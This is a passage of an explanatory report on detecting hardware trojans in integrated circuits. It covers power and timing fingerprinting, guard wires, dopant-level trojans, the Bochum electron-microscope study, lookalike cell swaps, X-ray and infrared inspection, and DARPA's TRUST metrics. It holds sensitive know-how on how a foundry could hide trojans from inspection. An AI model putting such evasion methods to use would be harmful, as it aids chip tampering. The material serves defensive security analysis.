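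These methods also need the netlist, which someone who buys a finished processor doesn't have. Defence buyers are usually in this position. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence systems are commercial products. COVERT, their set of AI-written test programs, doesn't need a netlist because it takes its rare events from an open-source processor. It covers 368 events, while an earlier method of this type, by Paria and colleagues, covered about ten. One of the two processors that stood in for purchased chips didn't have exactly the same instruction set as the open-source one. The programs still set off most of the triggers built from that processor's rarest events, so many rare events seem to carry over between designs.

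Hasan and colleagues developed the programs in simulation, where they could watch the internal signals. They counted a program as successful if it made the relevant signals change more often than an empty program did. A tester with a purchased chip can't watch those signals and has to assume the same events occur inside it.

### Fingerprinting a chip by its power or timing

Added circuitry draws some current and slows some signals even while the trigger is inactive. Agrawal and colleagues based a detection method on this in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). A laboratory runs the same tests on a few chips from a batch and records a side channel, meaning a physical by-product of computation such as power use, heat or radio emissions. It then takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain no trojan. Their measurements serve as a fingerprint, and the laboratory compares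 the rest of the batch with it.

Measurement errors are a minor problem, because the laboratory can repeat each measurement and take the average. Averaging does not remove process variation, because it is a property of the chip itself. Suppose that clean chips differ in current by a standard deviation of 2%, and a trojan adds 0.1%. If the laboratory sets its threshold so that 5% of clean chips fail, only about 5.5% of tampered chips will fail, which is barely better than picking chips at random.

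Agrawal and colleagues did much better than this by using the whole power trace instead of a single total. Clean chips tend to differ from one another in a few characteristic ways, such as drawing more current throughout. The method identifies these patterns and looks for a difference in the parts of the signal where clean chips barely vary. In simulations of encryption circuits, with process variation of up to ±7.5%, it detected trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. The smallest trojan they tried was 0.01% of the main circuit's size.

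That is impressive for a small circuit, but on a chip with 100 million gates, 0.01% is 10,000 gates. The shadow mode in the Illinois Malicious Processor needed only 1,341. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips.

Jin and Makris tried timing instead, because a trojan that is tiny relative to the chip may still be large relative to a single signal's path. They simulated 990 clean copies of their encryption circuit and 800 with trojans, varying the delays by up to ±7.5%. Measuring the delay at each of the circuit's 64 outputs for 163 test patterns gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the delays to three numbers, plotted each chip as a point in three-dimensional space, and drew the smallest convex shape that contained all the clean chips.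 They considered a chip suspect if any of its 64 points lay far outside the shape for that output.

Jin and Makris found every copy of three comparator trojans, each 0.13% of the circuit's size, but only 36% of the copies of a counter trojan that took up 0.76%. The comparators sat in the path of a signal and delayed it directly, while the counter only tapped a wire and slowed it slightly. How a trojan connects to the circuit can therefore matter more for detection than its size. Jin and Makris don't report how many new clean chips would fail the test, which is a real omission because each chip has 64 chances to fail.

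A2 taps its wire in the same way as the counter, which adds about one picosecond to a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. Only one of its gates sits in a signal's path, and that gate is on a reset line, where timing doesn't matter. In simulation, the ordinary trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, and the version with thicker insulation used about 0.005 microwatts. The processor used between 16,550 and 23,703 microwatts, depending on the benchmark, and the measurements varied by 3 microwatts either way, which is more than either trigger used.

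Testers can detect smaller trojan currents by measuring a smaller area of the chip. The New Mexico slides describe an experiment in which Aarestad and colleagues measured the current at four supply points on each of 45 manufactured chips. Each chip contained circuits that drew between 8 and 62 microamps to imitate a trojan. The researchers detected more of these imitations when they corrected for differences in the chips' power wiring. But A2's ordinary trigger draws at most about 0.5 microamps at the chip's one-volt supply, a sixteenth of the smallest current they tried.

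Another approach is to average measurements over many chips, as Ismari and colleagues proposed in 2016. Averaging cancels out random differences between chips but preserves the effect of a trojan present in all of them. In the example above, the trojan's effect is a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the laboratory would need about 3,600 chips for that effect to equal three standard errors. It would also need a reference accurate to well under 0.1%, and the method fails if the foundry altered only a few chips.

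Laboratories can also compare a chip with itself, for instance across two similar regions or across time in the same region. According to *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022), this approach, known as self-referencing, needs no golden chip and reduces the effect of differences between chips. Differences within a chip still affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues add that one such method, which compares a chip's current across time, works only if some test activates the trojan. An attacker can also cut the power to the trojan while it is dormant. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, built a trojan that evaded advanced fingerprinting this way.

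### Sensors, filled space and guard wires

Designers can build sensors into the chip. One type measures how long a signal takes to arrive by storing it a second time, using a slightly shifted clock, and adjusting the shift until the two stored values differ. Others detect bursts of heat or unusual fluctuations in the power supply. Yang and colleagues argue that A2 would escape all three, because it changes the privilege bit directly and uses so little power. Dubrova and colleagues point out a more general weakness, which is that the foundry also makes the sensors and could alter them so that they never raise an alarm.

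Yang and colleagues recommend a different kind of monitor, built from trusted circuits, that checks the processor's digital behaviour for anything its specification forbids, such as an unexplained change of privilege. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) addresses how to detect analogue trojans from inside the chip. A monitor might also look for the activity that charges the capacitor, since hundreds of divisions by zero in a row are conspicuous. However, the designer would have to guess which wires to watch, and an attacker at the foundry could alter any monitor made there.

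Another defence, called BISA, leaves the attacker no space by filling every gap in the layout with working logic. The design house can test this logic later, and removing any of it would cause a test to fail. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *T-TER*, consider filling every gap infeasible because designers need gaps to fit the wiring. Layouts are typically 60% to 80% full, and if companies could fill them completely, they would already do so to save money. Filling only the gaps near sensitive circuits is more practical, but A2's connections have no timing requirement, so the attacker can put the trigger further away and run a longer wire.

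Trippel and colleagues protect the wires instead, with a method called T-TER. A foundry attacker has to find space for the added circuit, attach it to a sensitive wire, and connect its parts. T-TER blocks the second step by surrounding each sensitive wire with guard wires, so the attacker would have to cut or move a guard wire to reach the one inside. To check for this, the design house sends an electrical pulse down the guard wire and times the reflections, which change if the wire's length or shape has changed. Using software that measures how exposed a layout is to attack, Trippel and colleagues found that the guard wires blocked even A2, with about 1% overhead.

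This is the most promising defence against A2, but it depends on several assumptions. The designers have to know which wires are sensitive, and someone has to test the guard wires on the finished chips with very precise equipment. Trippel and colleagues also assume that the foundry has no time to rebuild the whole layout before the delivery date. They consider only trojans that add circuitry, because in 2019 they knew of no stealthy, controllable trojan that worked by replacing existing parts. Guard wires would not stop the swapped cells that Dorschel and colleagues described in 2026, because those cells need no new wires. Those trojans have no trigger, which makes them easier to notice in use, but a design house that wants to find them before the chips are used has to look at the cells themselves.

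## Comparing finished chips with their designs under an electron microscope

If a design house suspects its foundry of adding a trojan, it can have a laboratory compare electron microscope pictures of a finished chip with the layout file. Unlike an electrical test, this works even if the trojan never activates and draws almost no current. But it finds only changes that are visible in the pictures, so a careful attacker will look for changes that don't show up there.

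### Changing the doping instead of the layout

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so factories add traces of other elements to it, a step called doping. One kind of dopant produces n-type silicon, which has spare electrons, and another produces p-type silicon, which has too few. Separate masks determine where each kind of dopant goes. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, describes trojans built by changing only those masks.

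Becker and colleagues explain the method with an inverter, which has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. The first transistor has p-type contacts that sit in a larger region of n-type silicon, called a well, which is wired to the supply. If the factory makes those contacts n-type, they connect directly to the well, so the output is permanently connected to the supply. They also made the second transistor's ground contact p-type, which cuts that transistor off from ground. The altered inverter always outputs 1, although every wire and transistor has kept its shape.

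This is how Becker and colleagues weakened the random number generator described in the previous section. They modelled the generator on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, but had no evidence that Intel's own chips contained such a change. To make the key and most of the seed constant, they altered four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 flip-flops, or 896 transistors in total.

The altered generator passed both the standard randomness tests and its own self-test. The self-test matters more because it was the only functional check on the finished circuit. Intel had left out the usual test connections because an intruder could misuse them. An attacker could instead have disabled the self-test's error signal, but it would look suspicious if no chip ever reported a fault, since some chips always have real defects.

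In a second trojan, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in part of an encryption circuit, which used a style of logic meant to stop its power use from revealing the key. For one combination of inputs, the altered gates let current flow from the supply to ground. The output is still correct for every input, so even checking the output for all possible inputs would not reveal the change. But someone who knows about it can work out the key from the extra current. In simulation, the power use had a correlation of 0.997 with the prediction for the correct key. Common power-analysis attacks by someone who didn't know about the trojan worked no better than on the clean circuit. The simulation left out measurement noise and the rest of the chip, so extracting the key from a real chip would be harder.

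If photographs can't show whether a chip is clean, a laboratory also can't confirm that a golden specimen is clean. The fingerprinting method of Agrawal and colleagues would then depend on reference chips that might contain the trojan.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reports a test on a real chip in which photographs did show the doping. Becker and colleagues had assumed that they would not, pointing out that companies already sold a similar technique for hiding circuits from competitors.

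Sugawara and colleagues' chip, made with a 180-nanometre process, contained an array of cells whose function depended only on doping, with ten copies of each of ten configurations. They polished the chip down to its contact layer, where the metal wiring meets the silicon. The contacts looked almost identical under an optical microscope, but under an electron microscope some were bright and others dark.

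A contact's brightness depends on its electric charge. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, which leaves the surface positively charged unless other electrons flow in to replace them. A contact connected to a large conducting region receives plenty of replacement electrons and looks bright. If the boundary between n-type and p-type silicon blocks the flow, the contact stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back, and looks dark. Doping determines where those boundaries are, so it also determines how bright each contact looks.

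There are four combinations of contact and well, since each can be n-type or p-type. At a magnification of 1,500, a p-type contact in an n-type well looked white and the other three combinations looked black. At 6,000 and above, all four looked different from one another. A p-type contact in an n-type well is the normal state of one of the two transistors in an inverter. Becker and colleagues' change would turn that contact from white to black, so pictures at the lower magnification should be enough to reveal it, at least on a chip this old.

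The laboratory has to photograph one extra layer, and Sugawara and colleagues judged that this costs as much as photographing the lowest metal layer. They estimated that an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates needs 77 pictures at the lower magnification. Distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification and so up to 16 times as many pictures, or up to roughly 1,200 for that circuit. Dubrova and colleagues considered such checks extremely difficult in practice for large designs with very small transistors. Twelve years after Sugawara's result, Dorschel and colleagues still expected doping-sensitive pictures of an entire chip to be costly and hard to obtain at a uniform quality. A foundry that changes the doping can therefore reasonably expect that nobody will pay to look for the change, even though it can now be detected.

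### The Bochum experiment

Until 2023, there was little public evidence of how well a laboratory could find even ordinary layout changes in a complete modern chip. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. These figures are nominal sizes for the smallest features, and newer processes have smaller ones. The researchers assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering happened at the foundry or in transit.

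Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured. The team couldn't add trojans to finished silicon, so Moos edited the design files. This produced mismatches between the chips and the files like those a dishonest foundry would cause. Other members of the team then had to find the mismatches without knowing where they were.

Moos made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file. According to the team's published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten replaced a working cell with filler, which does nothing, so the real chip appeared to have a cell that the foundry had added. The other six swapped working cells for others of the same size. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3,410,580 cells on the four chips.

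The cells are in the bottom layer of a chip, beneath all the wiring, so the laboratory reached them from the back. It removed most of the silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine, etched away the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched thousands of overlapping pictures together and aligned the resulting image with the design file. The stitching had slightly distorted the image, so the software had to shift, rotate and scale it and also correct its perspective, as if someone had photographed the chip at an angle.

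It then cut out the image of each cell and checked it against the file. Where the file showed filler, it looked for vias, which are vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots and are absent from filler cells. Where the file showed a working cell, it compared the image with that of another cell with the same label on the same chip, and flagged the cell if the two differed too much. For cell types that looked very similar, it compared only the pattern of vias. The team therefore needed a trustworthy design file but no golden chip.

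| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
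| False alarms, swapped cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Share of flags that were real | 7% | 63% | 40% | 2% |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. In total, imaging took about 146 hours and computing about 14 hours, not counting chip preparation.

The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, about one in every 6,600, so only 37 of its 554 flags, or about 7%, were real. An analyst can usually tell whether a flag is real by looking at the image, but can't check a slightly high power reading that way. Some false alarms came from dirt on the sample. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The team suggested working in a clean room with a microscope designed for chips.

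The team found all 16 added cells, which is encouraging because most of the trojans in earlier sections, including A2, need extra components. A foundry usually has to put these where the layout has filler. A2 escaped the electrical tests because it used so little power, but power use doesn't affect a photograph. The same inspection would therefore probably have flagged A2's capacitors and transistors, although nobody tried it on an A2 chip. The team photographed only the cell layer, so they would have missed a change to the wiring in higher layers that left every cell untouched.

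The result for swapped cells on the newest chip is much less certain, because detecting three out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Moos also made the changes at random, whereas a real attacker could study the cells first and choose two that look alike.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues, whose backdoored Ibex processors are described at the start, used the Bochum pictures to find out how much such an attacker would gain. Their team included Moos and two others from the 2023 study. They wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor pictures, which better equipment could fix, or from cells that really look the same.

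They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they took 50 copies of the cell from the chip, aligned them, and kept only the vias that appeared in most copies. A speck of dust might add a false via to one copy, but it is very unlikely to do so in the same place in 26 of them. They then laid one cell type over another and counted two vias as a match if they were closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is

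score = matched vias ÷ (matched vias + unmatched vias)

In their example, two versions of an OR gate share 12 vias. Three vias in one version and one in the other have no match, so the score is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that all the vias match, so they can't be used to tell the two cells apart. Dorschel and colleagues scored every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, because a wider cell wouldn't fit in the gap and swapping two equivalent cells wouldn't change what the chip does.

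Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. But at 28 nanometres, five pairs scored exactly 1. Four of them paired an inverter, which reverses its input, with a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, whose output is 1 when they match. The two cells in each pair always give opposite outputs, so Dorschel and colleagues call such swaps "invisible inversions".

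An attacker would have many places to make such a swap, since the 28-nanometre chip contained 5,379 copies of that XOR cell alone. The 90-nanometre library had one perfect pair, again XOR and XNOR. The 40-nanometre library's one perfect pair was the cells that supply a constant 1 and a constant 0, but that chip had only 31 of them. At 65 nanometres, the closest pairs scored 0.97.

The 2023 team's success in finding swapped cells depended on an attacker who chose the swaps at random. Dorschel and colleagues tested what would have happened if Moos had instead chosen the ten most similar pairs of cells on each chip. On the 90-nanometre chip, where the original team found all six swaps, comparing whole pictures of cells would have missed almost every such swap. At 28 nanometres, the original method of comparing patterns of vias failed for all ten pairs.

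#### The altered processors

Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs for the backdoors in Ibex. In the 65-nanometre version they exchanged XNOR and XOR cells in three places, and in the 28-nanometre version they exchanged inverters and buffers in two. The cells in each pair have their contacts in the same positions, so they didn't have to move any wires. These changes let any program read the keys and passwords that the processor is supposed to protect. The researchers could judge how the altered processors would look without manufacturing them, because almost all the cells they used already appeared in the Bochum pictures.

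The paper describes both versions as visually undetectable, but the evidence for this is stronger at 28 nanometres. At 65 nanometres, no pair of cells has identical vias, and the paper's own detector missed at most about 20% of swaps for eight of the ten most similar pairs and about half for the other two. An inspector needs to catch only one of the three swapped cells. Even if each swap escaped half the time, all three would escape only about one time in eight, assuming the misses are independent. In practice, the inspector's main difficulty at 65 nanometres would be false alarms.

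#### A better detector

The new detector finds the type of cell in the library that best matches each picture. It flags a cell only if that type fits clearly better than the one in the design file. A stray bright spot makes a cell look less like every type, so it should rarely cause a false alarm. When Dorschel and colleagues ran the detector on the 24 swaps from the original experiment, it found all of them.

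| Chip | 2023 method: swaps found | 2023 method: false alarms | New method: swaps found | New method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their figures show a fall on only two. The 65-nanometre pictures contain bright flaws that the software mistakes for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old method alongside the new one where this happens. An inspector who used the old method for the 65-nanometre chip and the new one for the rest would have found all 24 swaps with 143 false alarms, but that choice relies on hindsight. Some of the researchers also already knew the answers, so the new test was not blind in the way the original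 was.

Using the same pictures, the detector found the three swaps that the original team had missed, so those misses came from the software, not from the microscope or indistinguishable cells. The five perfect pairs are a separate problem that better software can't solve using vias alone. Dorschel and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as chips shrink, since denser cells tend to have more regular patterns. That is plausible, but they had only one library at each size, and most of the change occurred between 40 and 28 nanometres.

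They say the cells are indistinguishable only in pictures of this kind. Two cells with different functions must differ physically somewhere. Pictures of the lowest metal layer, taken from the front, would distinguish some similar pairs, but they would show little or no difference between the 90-nanometre XOR and XNOR cells. Pictures that show doping might distinguish more pairs, at the higher cost already described.

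#### Leaving out the lookalikes

Dorschel and colleagues recommend a cheaper solution, which is for designers to avoid these cells. The five pairs at 28 nanometres involve nine types of cell, each in eight variants, so they told their design software not to use any of the 72 variants. The software built the same Ibex processor from other cells, which increased its area by 0.013%, its delays by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%.

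The foundry still has the excluded cells and could put them on the chip. But the design no longer contains the cells they resemble, so each one would replace something that looks different. The remedy does not prevent tampering, so it helps only if someone later inspects the chip. It also leaves some very close pairs, scored at 0.99, whose cells differ by a single via. The new detector did much better on the first of these pairs than on the perfect pairs.

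A design house has to check each cell library only once, and can do so without photographing a chip if the foundry supplies the via positions. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to guarantee that no two cells in a library have the same via pattern. But none of this would help against Becker's trojans, because changing the doping doesn't move the vias.

### Judging a batch by the chips destroyed

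Milling and etching ruin a chip, so the laboratory can't certify the chip a customer will use. It can only examine some chips from a batch and draw conclusions about the rest. Steffen Becker, who worked on the Bochum study and is not the Becker behind the doping attack, told the trade fair COMPAMED that checking a few randomly chosen chips could rule out a trojan in the batch with high probability.

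Whether he is right depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If a fraction f of a large batch contains the trojan and the laboratory destroys n chips, the chance that at least one of them is a tampered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of the batch altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A foundry that alters the masks affects every chip printed from them, so the laboratory needs to examine only one. Altering the masks is the easiest way for a foundry to add a trojan, so sampling covers the most likely case. But an attacker targeting one customer could make a small run with a second set of masks, or replace some chips in transit. The Bochum team needed about 40 hours of imaging and computing for its 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, 299 chips would take one microscope nearly a year and a half of continuous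 work. The table also assumes that the laboratory always recognises a tampered chip. If it recognises only half of them, it has to destroy about twice as many chips.

The samples also have to represent the chips that will be used. A foundry that knows which chips the laboratory will receive can make sure those are clean, so the customer should choose them at random after delivery. A clean result from one batch is weak evidence that the next is clean, because the foundry could change the masks in between.

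Steffen Becker thought the method was worthwhile only when someone already had a concrete suspicion. A better microscope would cost several million dollars. The laboratory also needs parts of the layout, which a design house can supply but the buyer of an ordinary commercial processor usually can't.

### X-ray and infrared imaging

Inspectors could check every chip instead of a sample if they could look inside without damaging it. X-rays pass through a chip, and a computer can combine pictures taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model. The model would show the wiring as well as the cells, so inspectors could also detect the rerouted wires that the Bochum method misses.

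DARPA paid for some of the early work. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Inside a Chip* shows a 10-by-10-micrometre area of a 90-nanometre chip, from the contacts up to the third metal layer. Researchers imaged it with X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. The Bochum team photographed an area more than 9,600 times as large on the 28-nanometre chip.

Later work imaged larger areas in finer detail. Ordinary tomography rotates the sample in the beam, which is awkward for a flat chip because at some angles the X-rays must pass through its full width. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used laminography, which tilts the chip so that the beam always takes a fairly short path. According to *Nanolaminography dataset*, this gives a resolution better than 20 nanometres over large samples, and the operator can examine a wide area first and then zoom in.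 Diaz (2024), in *X-ray Tomography of a Data Processing Chip at 4 nm Resolution*, published data from the same institute that are several times sharper.

The main obstacle is therefore now access to synchrotrons rather than resolution, because few synchrotrons exist and many other researchers want to use them. Dorschel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that X-ray inspection of this kind still needed a synchrotron, and they treated electron microscopy as the more realistic option even though it destroys the chip.

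Infrared inspection needs much less equipment. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets some infrared through, so a camera can photograph the circuitry from the back of the chip. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with lightly modified digital cameras and infrared light at about 1,050 nanometres. DARPA's IRIS programme is a different project. The chip can stay on its circuit board, so in principle a customer could check every chip instead of a sample.

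A conventional infrared microscope can't separate features much closer together than half a wavelength, or about 500 nanometres here. On the Bochum team's 28-nanometre chip, the average cell covered 0.66 square micrometres, equivalent to a square about 800 nanometres on a side. An infrared picture would show such a cell as little more than a blur, so its vias couldn't be counted.

Huang proposes using infrared pictures to check the chip's large and medium-sized features, and self-tests to check the small ones. A trojan might try to recognise the self-test and supply the right answers, but that would take extra circuitry, which the infrared picture should reveal. This combination is sensible against trojans that add a block of logic, but Becker's random number generator passes its self-test with no extra circuitry. The keyed self-test that Dubrova and colleagues proposed would help here.

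The chip's packaging also has to leave a clear view of its back. In *IRIS*, a talk from December 2024, Huang said that the method works on "a select but common type of chip". Some designers now plan for it. Baochip (2025), a maker of open-source hardware, packages its Baochip-1x so that buyers can photograph the back to check that the chip isn't a fake or a substitute, which is much easier than finding two swapped cells.

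Designers could also make the cells easier to recognise. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals to build tiny metal structures into each type of cell that make it distinctive under near-infrared light, and to add optical markings to filler cells. An inspector could then identify cells without resolving their vias, but the design house would have to choose the markings before sending the layout to the foundry, and the foundry would have to make them.

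## DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs

Most of the researchers in the previous sections tested their methods on trojans they had made or chosen themselves. DARPA set up a stricter test in its TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme, where separate teams made the altered chips, searched them for trojans and scored the results. According to Defense Industry Daily, the Pentagon issued the first contracts in late 2007 and later followed TRUST with IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits).

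Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, explained the aim in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008). Specialist firms could already take a chip apart and list exactly what it contained, but this could take six months. DARPA wanted the answer much sooner, expressed as a number that buyers could consider alongside cost and availability.

### The three tasks

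The conference paper *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) divided the work into three tasks. In each, contractors compared a trusted version of the design with a later version that untrusted parties had handled.

The design task dealt with custom chips before they reached the foundry. Contractors might compare trusted source code with the netlist that commercial software produced from it, or compare a block bought from another firm with its specification.

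The foundry task was to compare a finished chip with its layout file, as the Bochum team later did in public. Collins wanted methods that could handle chips with features of 90 nanometres or less and nine or more layers, and that required stripping only one chip. He expected contractors to combine stripping with measurements that leave a chip intact.

The third task covered FPGAs, which customers configure by loading a file called a bitstream. Collins called these the dominant chips in modern weapons, and the vast majority came from factories abroad. The last steps of an FPGA design rely on the vendor's secret software, and in 2008 nobody outside the vendor could check the bitstream it produced. Collins wanted independent ways to check that a bitstream contains only the specified functions, that it loads correctly, and that nobody changes it afterwards. He also wanted a way to identify each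 individual FPGA, in case someone substituted another.

Luna Innovations, the contractor for FPGAs, developed software that can read the design inside a bitstream. In *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, Graf, Harper and Lerner define a sound design as one that gives the user the function its designer described "and no other function".

### The "if and only if" problem

Collins thought the design task was perhaps the hardest because of what he called the "if-and-only-if" problem. A processor should enter kernel mode if, and only if, the specification calls for it. Commercial design tools check the "if" condition by confirming that each specified function works, but they generally don't look for functions that nobody specified. The comparator described at the start of this report would pass because the chip still divides correctly.

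The second half is harder because it covers everything that the specification leaves out. "You can do very interesting things with an extra 1,000 transistors," Collins told Defense One, and he doubted that anyone would notice them among a billion others. An extra function also doesn't prove malice, since purchased blocks often contain functions that the buyer doesn't need, and FPGA vendors include functions that they don't disclose. An inspector who found every extra function would still have to decide which ones were legitimate.

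The design software is hard to trust. It is proprietary, has many millions of lines of code, changes constantly, and may have to contact its maker's servers to work. Collins suggested running a design through tools from different vendors and comparing the results. This could expose a trojan that one tool had added, but not a trojan in the design's own source code, because uncompromised tools would all reproduce it.

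Two uncompromised tools will usually build the same function from different gates, so an inspector needs to tell harmless differences from those that change what the circuit does. Boolean equivalence checking, one of the techniques in TRUST, does this by proving that two circuits give the same output for every input. The proof can succeed even when the gates differ, but it fails if an extra function affects any output. The method needs a complete and trusted reference, such as source code, because a written specification alone is not precise enough to compare with the circuit.

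### Who made the test chips and who searched them

MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which played the attacker. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California made the test articles, a common set of chips and software for all the contractors. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed the scoring. Raytheon coordinated the contractors, which included BAE Systems and Cadence, a maker of chip design software.

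In a list of its projects, USC Information Sciences Institute describes DARPA work in which a "black hat team" developed benchmark trojans and analysed what the "white hat" side could do. Contractors who don't set their own test can't tune it to suit their method. This tuning is a concern with detectors such as TrojanLoC, whose creators also made the dataset. The TrojAI programme later adopted a similar test design for neural networks. TRUST did not completely separate test-makers from contractors, though, because the institute that made the test articles also worked as a contractor on X-ray inspection. Collins does not explain how DARPA kept the two groups apart.

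TRUST had three one-year phases. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the Phase I targets, which served as "go/no-go" milestones.

| Phase I target | Custom chip design | Untrusted foundry | FPGA design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, per transistor | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm probability, per transistor | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Transistors in the tested chip | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
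| Time allowed, human and machine | 480 hours | 480 hours | 480 hours |

The lower detection target for custom chip design fits Collins's view that this was the hardest task. In each later phase, contractors had to examine more transistors in less time, with a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms. At the Phase I pace, examining a chip with a billion transistors would take about 550 years.

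### Why DARPA scored detections and false alarms

Wilt and colleagues assumed for TRUST that the adversary already had access. They therefore rejected the attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker might get in, which security engineers often start with to estimate how likely each one is. Collins had in mind a nation with its own modern chip industry and plenty of time. The program still had to measure whether an inspector would detect a change if the adversary made one.

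A supplier's good record doesn't show that a particular chip design is unaltered. An adversary may leave many designs alone because the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, then alter an important one. Wilt and colleagues concluded that inspectors have to establish trust separately for each design, using only data that trusted people have measured.

The programs needed to measure both detections and false alarms because a method can catch every trojan by flagging every transistor, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Adjusting a method's threshold to miss fewer trojans also raises its false alarm rate, and vice versa, so a fair comparison has to show both error rates at each setting.

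DARPA also set out to detect any change to the chip, whether or not it was a trojan. DARPA's *TRUST*, the agency's summary of the programme, presents this as a departure from looking specifically for trojans. A detector trained on known trojans may miss a new kind, as FANCI missed the trojans in *DeTrust*. Looking for any change avoids this problem, and the inspector doesn't have to guess the attacker's purpose or activate the trigger.

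Foundries also make harmless changes, which complicates comparisons. They add unused pieces of metal and cut holes in large pieces so that each layer polishes evenly, a practice engineers call "fill and cheese". Wilt and colleagues wanted comparisons to ignore these expected differences, so an attacker might try to disguise a malicious change as one of them.

#### What counts as one detection

The scores also depend on the unit that inspectors count. *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007) gives the example of a chip with a million transistors, two of them rogue. One test examines single transistors, finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.0004%. Another test shows only that an adder containing 2,048 transistors doesn't work properly. It scores 100% for detection because both rogue transistors are in the adder, but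 it also flags 2,046 good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

That would fail the Phase I target, even though the test correctly identified the chip as altered. The scoring favours methods that locate changes. This makes sense if an analyst has to examine every flag, but a buyer who only wants to know whether to accept the chip would prefer the adder test.

Wilt and colleagues also calculated how large a trial has to be. To show with 90% confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a trial with no false alarms must include at least 2,302 good transistors, because a method with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of getting through that many without an error. On a chip with 100,000 transistors, a method can raise up to 87 false alarms and still meet that standard. To show a detection rate of 90% with the same confidence, it has to find 21 of 21 altered transistors,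 or 913 of 1,000.

These figures are for tests that give a separate result for each transistor. Comparing a chip's power use with a fingerprint gives only one result per chip, so by the same calculation a laboratory would need to test about 2,300 clean chips to show the same false-alarm rate.

Errors in detecting a trojan's transistors often have a common cause, so even a large trojan can be missed. If errors were independent, a method with a 90% chance of detecting each altered transistor would have a one in ten billion chance of missing all ten in a ten-transistor trojan. But a microscope that can't show doping would miss all 896 altered transistors in Becker and colleagues' random number generator. Wilt and colleagues recognised that combining methods raises a similar problem, since two methods may fail on the same trojan. They proposed using a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities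 depend on one another, to avoid overstating the combined detection rate.

### How often a flag is right

Even with accurate scores, a buyer can't work out how likely a flagged chip is to contain a trojan without also knowing how common tampering is.

Suppose attackers have altered 1 chip design in 1,000, and a test flags 90% of altered designs and 0.1% of clean ones. (These rates are for whole designs, unlike DARPA's.) Out of a million designs, the test flags 900 of the 1,000 altered ones and 999 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 900 of the 1,899 flagged designs, or about 47%, have been altered.

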